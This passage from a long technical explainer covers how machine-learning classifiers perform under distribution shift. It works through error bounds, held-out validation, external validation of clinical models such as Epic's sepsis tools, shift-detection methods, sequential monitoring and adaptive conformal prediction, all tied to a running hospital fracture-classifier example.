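| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% | 8.4 points |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 points | 26% | 8.5 points |
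| Critic using features | 28.1 points | 100% | None |
| Critic using output scores | 15.0 points | 99% | 0.1 points |
| Critic using output scores, no sampling allowance | 8.3 points | 76% | 7.2 points |

An estimator equally likely to be too high or too low would have about 50% in the third column. All four overestimated accuracy more often than that, and their errors grew as the true accuracy fell, so they were least reliable under the largest shifts. The critic's bound remained valid even when accuracy dropped by 70%. But with domain-adversarial training, the bound based on output scores held for only 75% of shifts.

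Part of the looseness comes from small samples. Some tests had only 68 new images, for which the sampling allowance alone is at least 18 points. The rest arises because the critic can disagree with the classifier so freely. Suppose emergencies rise from 20% to 50% of cases and the features show which patients are emergencies. A critic could then disagree with the classifier about every emergency patient, a discrepancy of 30 points. The bound would be at least 35%, as it was for the total variation set, although the true error rate is 8%.

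Labels collected later can prove that the assumption was true if the observed deployment error is so far below the bound that chance could not explain the gap. Among shifts with at least 500 test images, Rosenfeld and Garg could prove the assumption in 56% of cases using features and 26% using output scores, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each time. The other cases were inconclusive. Each proof applies only to the shift that produced the labels, so the assumption could still fail at another hospital.

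### A tighter version and its extension to language

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) aims to make the bound less pessimistic. Where old and new inputs overlap, the original method trains the critic both to agree and to disagree on similar cases. *ODD* trains another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and gives less weight to disagreement on new inputs that this classifier cannot easily tell from old ones.

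In Mishra and Liu's tests with output scores, again without domain-adversarial training, the bound's average distance from the true error rate fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points. But the share of shifts for which the bound held also fell from 99% to 93%, below the chosen confidence level of 99%. Mishra and Liu suspect that their method sometimes overestimates the overlap.

The new version also assumes that errors in the overlapping region contribute no more to the error rate in deployment than they did in the past. The emergency example violates this assumption, because all its inputs are in the overlapping region but the error rate rises to 8%. If the method gave no weight to disagreement on overlapping inputs, its bound would stay near 5%, apart from the sampling allowance. In practice the weights change gradually, so the bound may not fall that far.

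Mishra and Liu also show that if the correct labelling rule differs between the old and new settings, the λ of the classical bound returns as an extra term in the original bound, and its size cannot be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Both versions therefore assume a single labelling rule, which sets λ to zero. A hospital with a stricter definition of the disease would violate this assumption.

Mishra and Liu added one language dataset, the online comments that Garg and colleagues had used, and reported encouraging results, but the task is still classification with a fixed list of labels. They leave large language models to future work because free text would require new definitions of disagreement and overlap. When two classifiers give different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, but two differently worded answers can both be right.

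### When unlabelled inputs are enough

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, study which data developers need in order to learn an accurate classifier for a new setting. Their results also bear on estimating error, because developers could compare an existing classifier's answers with those of the newly learned one. They start with a list of feature maps, which reduce each input to certain properties, and assume that at least one map on the list meets three conditions:

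- It keeps all the information needed to classify past cases as accurately as possible.
- It places every new case close to some past case.
- Past and new cases that it places close together have the same best answer.

Suppose one map measures only how dark a line on the bone is, and the other only how jagged its edge is. If the past data include healthy adults with smooth dark lines, such as blood-vessel channels, classifying by darkness alone would misclassify them, so the past data are enough to rule out the darkness map.

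If the record has no such adults, both maps may classify past cases perfectly. Unlabelled scans of children can still rule out the darkness map if growth plates are much darker than any line in the record, because that map would then place the scans far from every past case. But growth plates might be as dark as adult fractures and as smooth as healthy adult bone. Both maps would then place the scans close to past cases but classify them in opposite ways, and only labels could show which map is right.

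In general, past data are enough if every map that meets the first condition also meets the other two. Adding unlabelled new inputs is enough if every map that meets the first two also meets the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that when the relevant requirement isn't met, any learning method that uses only those data fails on some closely related problem. The number of labels needed then depends on how complex the list of maps is. If each map selects K of D measurements, this complexity is at most K log D, so adding many candidate measurements requires relatively few extra labels.

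Unlike reweighting, this theory allows inputs outside the historical support. But without labels, developers cannot check whether the list contains a suitable map. The results for unlabelled data also don't specify how large a sample has to be.

### Choosing between an estimate and a bound

An accurate estimate is more useful for comparing options than for enforcing a limit. If the developers could label cases at only three of 30 candidate hospitals, they could use average thresholded confidence to find the three with the highest estimated error rates. However, an estimate of 8% would be weak evidence that the 21st hospital's error rate is below 10%, because in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests such estimates were off by 6.7 points on average and were too low for 70% of shifts.

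The critic's bound is better suited to decisions in which accepting a bad classifier does much more harm than rejecting a good one. But with a strict limit on error, using it may mean rejecting nearly every classifier. If the bound exceeded the true error rate by the average of 15 percentage points, a classifier with a 5% error rate would get a bound of 20%. The gap could be smaller with a large sample and a mild shift.

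Developers can also add a safety margin to an estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg set this margin using all but one of their datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. With a target of 95%, the adjusted estimate from average thresholded confidence was at or above the true error rate for 94.4% of shifts. It differed from the true error rate by 15 points on average, the same as the critic. But when it was too low, it was almost 9 points too low on average, compared with 0.1 for the critic. More unlabelled scans would not prevent these failures, because they depend on the kind of shift, not the sample size.

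The hospital may not need to choose if it can label a few hundred of its own cases, picked at random. It can then compute an exact bound from those labels without assuming anything about how its patients differ from those in the record.

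## Testing a bound on held-out conditions

Labels from the 21st hospital are the best evidence about it, but they come late. Before then, the developers can simulate the move with the data they have by treating part of the record as the new hospital, building the bound from the rest, and checking whether it holds on the part they set aside.

### Choosing what to hold out

The procedure has four steps:

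1. Choose the variable along which deployment will differ from the record, such as hospital, date or patient age.
2. Set aside whole hospitals, whole periods or a whole range of ages.
3. Train the classifier, choose its settings and calculate the bound using only the remaining data.
4. On the held-out cases, record how often the bound or prediction sets hold, how wide they are, how well they cover the worst subgroup and how often the system abstains.

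The last step requires all four figures because a method can do well on one by doing badly on another. For example, a system that lists every diagnosis for every patient has perfect coverage but is useless.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise developers to decide what will be new in deployment before they split the data. If a system will be reading brain recordings from new people, 600 recordings from 30 people count as 30 observations. Repeating a random split of the recordings many times makes the score more stable, but each repetition tests the system on people whose recordings were also used in training. The test can also be compromised if developers select features using data from all 20 hospitals and only then set one aside, because information about that hospital has already reached the classifier.

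The developers could hold out each of the 20 hospitals in turn, although Baygin and colleagues warn that such estimates are very uncertain when there are few sites. This rotation can't test the rank bound described earlier, because any 20 hospitals would give the same result. The bound is the highest error rate among the other 19 hospitals, so, ties aside, it fails in exactly one of the 20 rounds, when the worst hospital is held out.

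Choosing the held-out hospitals by a variable is more informative. Suppose the 21st hospital expects an unusually large share of emergencies. The developers could set aside the five past hospitals with the largest shares and use the highest error rate among the other 15 as the bound. If the share of emergencies were unrelated to error rates, the chance that three or more of the five exceeded the bound would be less than 1%, because the three hospitals with the highest error rates among all 20 would have to be in that group. Three hospitals exceeding the bound would therefore be strong evidence that it is too low for hospitals with many emergencies.

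### An engineering benchmark with three degrees of shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) applied this kind of test to 12 methods on seven public datasets. Each method predicts a number and gives an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The researchers compared three degrees of shift between the training and test data. With no shift, they split the data at random. Under soft shift, the test cases came disproportionately from one end of the range of a variable such as temperature, but the training data still covered the whole range. Under hard shift, the test cases came from conditions that were rare or absent in the training data.

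The table shows the hard shifts. The fourth column compares the typical prediction error with its level without a shift. The last column is for weighted conformal prediction, the only one of the 12 methods that can abstain.

| Predicted quantity | Training conditions | Test conditions | Growth in error | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days old | 3.6 times | 97% |
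| Heating needs of buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6 times | 100% |
| Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours | 1.4 times | 95% |
| Water resistance of yacht hulls | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70 times | 100% |
| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24–27 knots | 14 times | 100% |
| Remaining life of jet engines | One kind of fault | A second kind of fault added | 1.4 times | 37% |
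| Carbon monoxide, from a cheap sensor | March to November | December to April | 2 times | 68% |

Without shift, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test cases on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage for the 11 methods that always give an interval fell to between 40% and 75%. The next table gives averages over the datasets for seven of the methods, with interval width as a fraction of the full range of the predicted quantity.

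| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Quantile forest (trees) | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Split conformal (trees) | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
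| NGBoost (trees) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Weighted conformal (trees), answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 0.36 |

Under soft shift, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average for 10 of the 12 methods, even though the averages suggest fairly little harm. On three datasets, the subgroups were ranges of the variable that shifted, so the worst subgroup was the part of the test data furthest from the training data.

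Under hard shift, coverage depended more on the kind of shift than on the method. On the five datasets where the test cases lay outside the training range, the 11 methods covered 46% of cases on average. On the engine and sensor data, where most inputs resembled the training data but their relation to the outcome had changed, the average was 81%. Lawal and colleagues found no consistent ranking of methods under hard shift, so the benchmark does not identify a method that developers can safely use by default. With only seven datasets, however, it could reveal only large differences between methods.

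The sensor data also show that a test on earlier months can miss a drop in coverage in winter. In one run, the Gaussian process covered at least 93% of held-out hours from before December, but only 69–74% of hours in each month from December to March.

### Why the intervals failed

Methods based on decision trees failed because a tree predicts the same value for every input beyond its last split. For buildings with 40% glazing, two of these methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value they learned at 25% glazing. The observed average was 25.4. The tree-based intervals covered only 2–4% of these buildings and none of the yacht tests at higher speeds. Conformal calibration couldn't fix this because it widens the intervals by an amount calculated from data on which the predictions were accurate.

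A Gaussian process is a model whose intervals widen as inputs move away from the training data. How fast they widen depends on its kernel, a formula for how strongly the outcomes at two inputs are related. Past data cannot show which kernel suits conditions outside their range. On the ship's turbine, the intervals from one kernel covered every hard-shift case, but they were twice as wide as the full range of the data, too wide to be useful to an engineer. When the researchers tuned the model on past data, they got a different kernel, and coverage fell to 80%. On the heating data, replacing that first kernel raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

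A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks, here five, trained separately on the same data. Its intervals widen where the networks disagree. Under hard shift, wider intervals tended to have larger errors (median rank correlation 0.65), but the intervals were still too narrow and covered only 60% of cases. Developers could use some labelled cases from the new conditions to choose a single factor for widening every interval, and this would keep the useful ordering. The researchers did not test whether a factor learned from past data would be large enough.

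### Abstention, tuning and calibration

The weighted method abstained on 85% of hard-shift cases on average. In the five datasets where the test cases lay outside the training range, it abstained on 98%, as it should when old and new inputs don't overlap. But abstaining was not a complete safeguard. On the concrete data, the method answered only about eight cases per run, and its intervals covered 67% of them.

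The method also abstained under soft shift, on up to 76% of cases in the yacht data, because it had too little data. A 95% interval needs at least 19 equally weighted calibration cases, and after weighting, the yacht data had an effective sample size of seven. Errors in the estimated weights did not cause the abstentions. The researchers had created most of the soft shifts themselves and knew the exact weights, and using these instead of the estimates raised abstention slightly, from 26% to 28%.

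A hospital has to plan for abstentions as well as errors. If the classifier abstained on 85% of scans, radiologists would still have to read those scans, and the coverage figure would apply only to the other 15%.

Lawal and colleagues tuned each method using only data from the training conditions, as developers would have to before deployment. They scored intervals on their width and how far they missed. Settings that improved this score on past data also tended to improve it on test data without shift (rank correlation 0.33) and under soft shift (0.40). Under hard shift the correlation was 0.04, and the tuned settings beat the defaults in only 49% of comparisons. Developers who choose a radius by trying values on data from familiar conditions can expect the same problem. The benchmark doesn't show whether tuning on a held-out range would work better, because the tuning cases came from the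 same conditions as the training cases.

Calibrating on the wrong unit reduced coverage even without shift. The jet-engine data contain many measurements of each engine. When the researchers calibrated split conformal prediction on randomly chosen measurements instead of whole engines, coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, and in the worst subgroup from 90% to 78%. The model had trained on other measurements from the calibration engines, so its errors on those engines were unusually small, which made the intervals about a quarter narrower.

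### Four ways to split the same steel data

The choice of held-out unit can matter more than any other part of the test. In *SteelAgent*, Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of testing models that predict the tensile strength of steel. They held out random records, whole grades of steel, whole families of related grades, or all the records from one source. R² compares a model's squared errors with those from always predicting the average strength, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0.

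| Held out | R² | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.86 | 91.0% | 378 MPa |
| Whole grades | 0.67 | 83.1% | 357 MPa |
| Whole families | 0.11 | 76.1% | 385 MPa |
| Whole sources | 0.17 | 37.6% | 412 MPa |

(The intervals come from a related model, whose R² differed somewhat from the figures in the second column.)

A random split would have suggested that the intervals were slightly better than promised. But for a new source, more than six in ten intervals missed the true strength. Their average width rose by only 9%, so an engineer looking at them would have had little sign of the problem.

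R² was lowest for new families, but coverage was lowest for new sources. A developer who had tested only on new families might expect about 76% coverage and get half that on data from a new laboratory.

The best choice of inputs also depended on the test. Adding features derived from metallurgy raised R² by 0.25 for one model when the researchers held out families. In a separate test on four grades measured in a laboratory, adding such features lowered R² by 0.36 for the same kind of model. The two tests used different data and different sets of features, so they don't show why the effect reversed. The four splits in the table also include somewhat different records, and Volkov and colleagues did not have the individual predictions needed for a stricter comparison.

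They also ran a simulation with 12 groups of data, using intervals designed for 90% coverage. When they held out random cases, coverage averaged 90.6%. When they held out two randomly chosen groups, it averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points between runs. The intervals could therefore appear to transfer well in one run and fail badly in another generated the same way.

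### Medical models at new hospitals

External validation tests a finished model on patients from places not involved in its development. Many hospitals use predictive models from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, and independent researchers have compared the performance of several of these models with the company's own figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 such studies. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

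| Model | Epic's figure | Average in outside studies | Range in outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Death within a set period | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |

Every outside result for the first sepsis model was below Epic's range. For the deterioration model, the average was almost exactly as advertised, but individual results were as low as 0.63, in a group of COVID-19 patients. Even an accurate average can therefore overstate how well a model performs at a particular hospital. Patel and colleagues add that unfavourable studies may be less likely to be published, in which case the real averages are lower still.

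Epic's figures came from one site for the readmission model and three sites for each of the other models. Even if hospitals are exchangeable, the rank argument allows up to a 1 in 4 chance that a model tested at three sites will do worse at the next hospital than at any of them, and up to a 1 in 2 chance that a model tested at one site will do worse at the next.

Distribution shift may not explain the whole gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the first sepsis model also had design problems. It used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors who order them often already suspect an infection, and its developers had compared its predictions with nonclinical records of who had sepsis.

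The second version of Epic's model did better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The four systems got 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, so the prediction was roughly right and, if anything, low.

But the AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and a hospital also has to choose the score that triggers an alert. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 at one hospital system and 37 at another. If the first system had used the second's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it intended. So a test can support a claim about ranking without supporting one about missed cases. Every system also adjusted the model before testing it, so the study can't show how the original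 model would have performed without local data.

The result can even depend on what counts as one prediction. The second sepsis model updates each patient's score throughout a hospital stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 31,951 hospital stays, the model's AUROC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began and 0.62 counting every prediction separately. Both figures are correct, but a nurse deciding whether to act on the latest alert needs the second.

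Systems that read scans show a similar gap. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) combines studies of software that detects bleeding inside the skull. The sensitivity of commercial systems (the share of real bleeds they detect) was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical use than in controlled tests. For epidural bleeds, which occur between the skull and the brain's outer lining, it was 13.4 points lower. The share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell much less, so a hospital that monitored only false alarms could overlook the decline.

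### What a passed test shows

A clear failure on a held-out condition disproves the bound for that condition. A pass shows that the bound held under one shift that the developers could simulate from historical data. How strongly this supports the bound under the next shift depends on how similar the two shifts are. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, treats external validation as a minimum requirement and warns that success at one outside site does not guarantee it at another.

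Suppose the bound holds at one held-out hospital, and that this hospital and future ones are independent draws from the same population. The developers can then say with 95% confidence only that the bound fails at no more than 95% of hospitals. A bound that fails at 90% of hospitals would still pass a single test 10% of the time. Twenty independent passes would lower the limit to the 14% calculated earlier, but 20 rounds of holding out one hospital at a time aren't independent, because any two rounds share most of their data.

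Sampling error can make a hospital wrongly pass or fail the test. A held-out hospital with 35 errors in 500 cases (7%) passes an 8% bound, although its true error rate could be about 9%. A hospital with a true error rate of exactly 8% has about a 40% chance of recording 42 or more errors in 500 cases (8.4%) and appearing to fail.

A pass counts for much less if the developers changed the bound to get it. Suppose the bound fails at a held-out hospital, and they increase the radius until it passes. They have now used that hospital to set the radius, so they need another one for the test. They could use 15 hospitals to build and adjust the bound and leave five unused until the final test. This leaves fewer hospitals for each purpose, but the final test still uses hospitals that had no influence on the bound.

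The held-out shift should also be about as large as the one expected in deployment. The children at the 21st hospital have an average age of 8, ten years below the youngest patients in the record. The developers could test a shift of that size by building a bound from patients aged 28 and over and checking it on 18-year-olds. If the error rate is at most 5% at age 28 and rises by at most 2 percentage points for each year below that, the bound at 18 is 25%. An observed error rate of 6% would fall well within that bound, but so would almost any plausible result, so passing the test would be only weak evidence for the assumption. A limit of 0.2 points a year would give a bound of 7%, which is much harder to meet.

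Even the stricter test would provide little evidence about children. Most growth plates have closed by 18, so open growth plates, the feature most likely to cause classification errors, are missing from both the data used to build the bound and the data used to test it.

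## Detecting that deployment has left the assumed conditions

The 21st hospital could start outside the conditions its bound assumes, or drift outside them years later. The earlier 8% bound, for example, may not hold if emergencies exceed half of cases or the error rate within a department rises. But if the hospital detects the failure within a few days and stops using the classifier, it can limit the number of errors in the meantime.

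Some conditions are easy to check. A date of birth shows immediately that a patient is a child. If the hospital handles 1,000 cases a day and emergencies rise to 55%, a single day's count will usually show that the share has passed 50%. Changes that nobody named in advance, and changes in the error rate itself, are much harder to detect. The table compares four kinds of detector.

| Detector | What it examines | What it can miss | Common cause of false alarms |
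|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | A batch of new inputs | Shifts that affect only a few cases | Harmless changes in the inputs |
| Out-of-distribution score | One input at a time | New inputs that the classifier treats as familiar | Familiar inputs that are hard to classify |
| Disagreement test | A batch of new inputs, classified by several models | Mistakes that all the models share | Inputs that divide the models but not the classifier's accuracy |
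| Sequential test on outcomes | Labelled new cases, one after another | Any increase in error, until enough labels arrive | Chance runs of errors |

Only a test on outcomes can detect a conditional shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If the 21st hospital adopts a stricter definition of the disease, its scans stay the same, so the other three detectors miss the change. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) states that covariate shift is the only kind identifiable without labels. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that other kinds are detectable under further assumptions. For example, when a disease becomes more common, the mix of scans usually changes too.

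### Comparing batches of inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. For a single measurement, such as brightness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of old and new scans that fall below each value and takes the largest difference. With 32 measurements, the developers can test each one separately, using 1/32 of the accepted overall false-alarm rate for each test.

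*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many versions of this approach on handwritten digits and small photographs. It simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and the removal of some images of one class. The best version overall tested the classifier's output probabilities instead of the pixels. That version detected 19% of shifts from 10 new images, 47% from 100, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. When a shift affected only 10% of the images, it detected 25% of shifts from 100 images and 54% from 1,000. If a model trained on adults were used in a hospital where one patient in ten is a child, the shift could therefore go unnoticed for some time if nobody checked ages.

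Some of the detected shifts did no harm. In one trial, the new images showed objects from the opposite side to the old ones. The test detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. The test also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, because people had written the sixes slightly differently. As *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes, such tests take no account of the model's performance, so they can be too sensitive. With enough data, they will flag a scanner that makes every image slightly brighter.

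Rabanser and colleagues suggested a way to judge whether a shift is harmful. A second classifier learns to tell new images from old ones, and experts label only the images that it most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier does badly on those, the shift is probably harmful. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample.

### Scoring single cases

An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual one input looks, so that the system can abstain from giving a diagnosis. Some scores measure the distance between the input's features (the numbers the classifier computes just before its final step) and those of past cases. Others use the classifier's uncertainty about which diagnosis to give.

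Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither the distance between features nor the classifier's uncertainty shows whether an input comes from a new distribution. A classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes. They trained one on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and a standard distance score rated a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar image only 54% of the time. Uncertainty is also unreliable, because it can be high for a familiar scan that is hard to classify and low for a new kind of scan that looks like an obvious fracture.

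They also tested 14 image classifiers with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Scores based on uncertainty also accepted more than 60% of images of new kinds. Suppose a score performed like this at the 21st hospital, where 100 of the 1,000 daily patients were children. The score would flag about 40 children and 45 adults each day, and the other 60 or so children would receive an ordinary diagnosis.

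Detection scores improved only slowly as models grew larger. With the largest model tested, even a detector trained on examples of both the familiar and the new images ranked them wrongly more than 5% of the time. Training a classifier to be unsure about sample outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but reduced its accuracy by over 10% on altered images that it should have been able to classify.

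Theory explains why no score works everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of new input if new and familiar inputs may overlap. Standard neural networks can't learn to do so even without overlap, unless the number of possible inputs is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that ruling out overlap does not always make this possible, even if the algorithm can collect as many past cases as it needs. Any finite record leaves gaps between cases, and an input in a gap might be a new kind or an unrecorded example of a familiar kind.

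Detection becomes possible if every new kind of input lies more than a known distance from all familiar ones. The method then accepts any input within that distance of a past case and flags everything else. It never accepts a new kind of input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as data accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many past cases are enough. A smoothness condition on either distribution can replace the minimum distance. But the developers can't learn the minimum distance from adult scans, because it depends on what children's scans look like.

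### Testing for harmful disagreement

Disagreement tests try to ignore harmless shifts by using models like the critic described earlier, which learns to disagree with the classifier on new inputs but not on past ones. The 2022 test for harmful covariate shift, known as Detectron, trains such models during deployment. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid this extra training with a method called D3M:

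1. Train the classifier with a final layer that gives a range of plausible output scores for each scan.
2. Take a batch of past scans that played no part in training, and draw many alternative sets of answers from those ranges. Record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's usual answers.
3. Repeat this for many batches and use a high percentile of the recorded rates, such as the 90th, as the alarm threshold.
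4. Calculate the same rate for each batch of new scans, and raise an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

The table shows how often several methods detected shifts known to reduce accuracy. Each method had a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Method | Heart disease, 10 cases | Heart disease, 50 cases | Photographs, 10 cases | Photographs, 50 cases | Tissue slides, 10 cases | Tissue slides, 50 cases |
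|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on classifier outputs | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Classifier that separates old from new | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Deep ensemble | 13% | 64% | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

With ten cases, many of the detection rates were close to 10%, so an alarm from those methods meant very little. Detectron and D3M did much better on the tissue slides, where the new images came from a different hospital. But D3M's results for heart disease had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs at 50 cases, so a hospital that trained the monitor only once could get a much worse detector than the average suggests.

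Nguyen and colleagues also tested a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on records from before 2018 and applied it to records from later half-years. Its accuracy hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms, while other methods raised more. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added patients from other age groups to the test data, its accuracy fell and every method detected the change.

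These tests still miss mistakes that all the models share, and adding historical data can make this worse. Li and colleagues show that plausible models become more alike as familiar data accumulate, so their disagreement becomes less useful for detecting new kinds of input.

### How long a rise in error takes to detect

Labelled outcomes remove this blind spot but take time to collect. Suppose the 21st hospital confirms the diagnosis for a random 10% of its 1,000 daily cases. To distinguish an error rate of p₁ from the historical rate p₀, it needs about

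n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

labelled cases. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Telling 8% from 5% takes about 380 labelled cases, or four days. In that time the classifier makes about 115 more errors than it would have made at 5%.

| New error rate | Labelled cases needed | Days | Extra errors by then |
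|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,120 | 31 | 310 |
| 8% | 380 | 4 | 115 |
| 10% | 150 | 1.5 | 75 |

Small increases can cause more extra errors in total than large ones, because they take much longer to detect. The figures also assume that labels arrive immediately. If a confirmed diagnosis takes two weeks, a rise to 8% causes another 420 extra errors. Labelling every case would reduce the original 115 extra errors to about 11.

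The hospital should also test whether the error rate exceeds the historical 5%, rather than whether it exceeds the 10% limit. If the rate jumps to 13%, the first test needs about 64 labelled cases and the second about 670.

These calculations describe a single test. If the hospital repeated it on every new batch of 380 cases, it would expect about five false alarms a year. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents sequential tests that allow continuous checking without raising the false-alarm rate. The tests also ignore shifts that don't substantially increase the loss.

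A simple sequential test keeps a score that starts at 1. Each labelled error multiplies the score by 8/5 (1.6), and each correct diagnosis multiplies it by 92/95 (about 0.97). If cases are independent and the true error rate is 5% or less, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the error rate is 8% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 400 labelled cases on average.

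A later rise takes much longer to detect, because after ten normal days the score will typically have fallen to about 0.001 and must still reach 20. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This makes false alarms inevitable eventually, but with an alarm threshold of 36,500 they occur on average no more than once in 36,500 labelled cases, or one year here. A rise to 8% then takes roughly 12 days to detect and causes about 360 extra errors. The hospital could shorten this delay by using simulations to find a lower threshold with the same false-alarm rate. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives another method for changes that begin at an unknown time, and shows that its expected delay depends inversely on the size of the rise in risk.

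Recent work tries to reduce the number of labels needed for detection. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from researchers at JPMorgan Chase, replaces true errors with estimated ones and adjusts the alarm threshold to allow for mistakes in the estimates. The method controlled false alarms in tests on several kinds of shift, but it can still miss a conditional shift.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the average risk since deployment exceeds its normal level. This average responds slowly to a late change. For example, if the error rate rises from 5% to 8% after 100 days, the average takes another 50 days to reach 6%.

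*WATCH* (2025) is also designed to identify the cause of an alarm. It adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm for harmful shifts, which it classifies as either a conditional shift or inputs outside the historical support. Knowing the cause would help the hospital choose a response. It would need new labels if definitions had changed, but might have the model abstain if new kinds of patient had appeared.

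### Prediction sets that adapt to feedback

Instead of only raising an alarm, a system can adjust its prediction sets as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this with a single number, αₜ, the share of misses that the method currently aims for. After each case it changes to

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target share of misses, errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and their step size of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and makes the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005.

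The method guarantees long-run average coverage for any sequence of data, with no assumption about the shift. If αₜ falls below zero, the system lists every diagnosis, so it cannot miss and αₜ has to rise again. The reverse happens above 1. Because αₜ stays within these limits, the misses cannot exceed their target number by much. After T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

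In this example the limit is 181/T, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 labelled cases. With 100 labels a day, however, it takes 18 days to guarantee even 80% average coverage. Coverage on any particular day is not guaranteed. A system could average 90% coverage by listing every diagnosis on nine days and none on the tenth, although its lists would be useless on all ten days.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would vary. Its coverage over two-year periods stayed close to 90% for all 12 companies, including Fannie Mae, whose forecasts failed badly without adaptation during the 2008 financial crisis. But coverage can be poor for a week even when the two-year average is close to 90%. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods. These bounds depend on how quickly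 the distribution changes. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) updates past errors as well as new ones to speed up adaptation, but its guarantee still concerns the long-run average.

The long-run guarantee can also make coverage less stable when nothing has shifted, as Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) explain in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. Over 10,000 cases, perfect 90% prediction sets miss 1,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A rule that allows much less variation forces the method to compensate for chance by making some sets too large and others too small.

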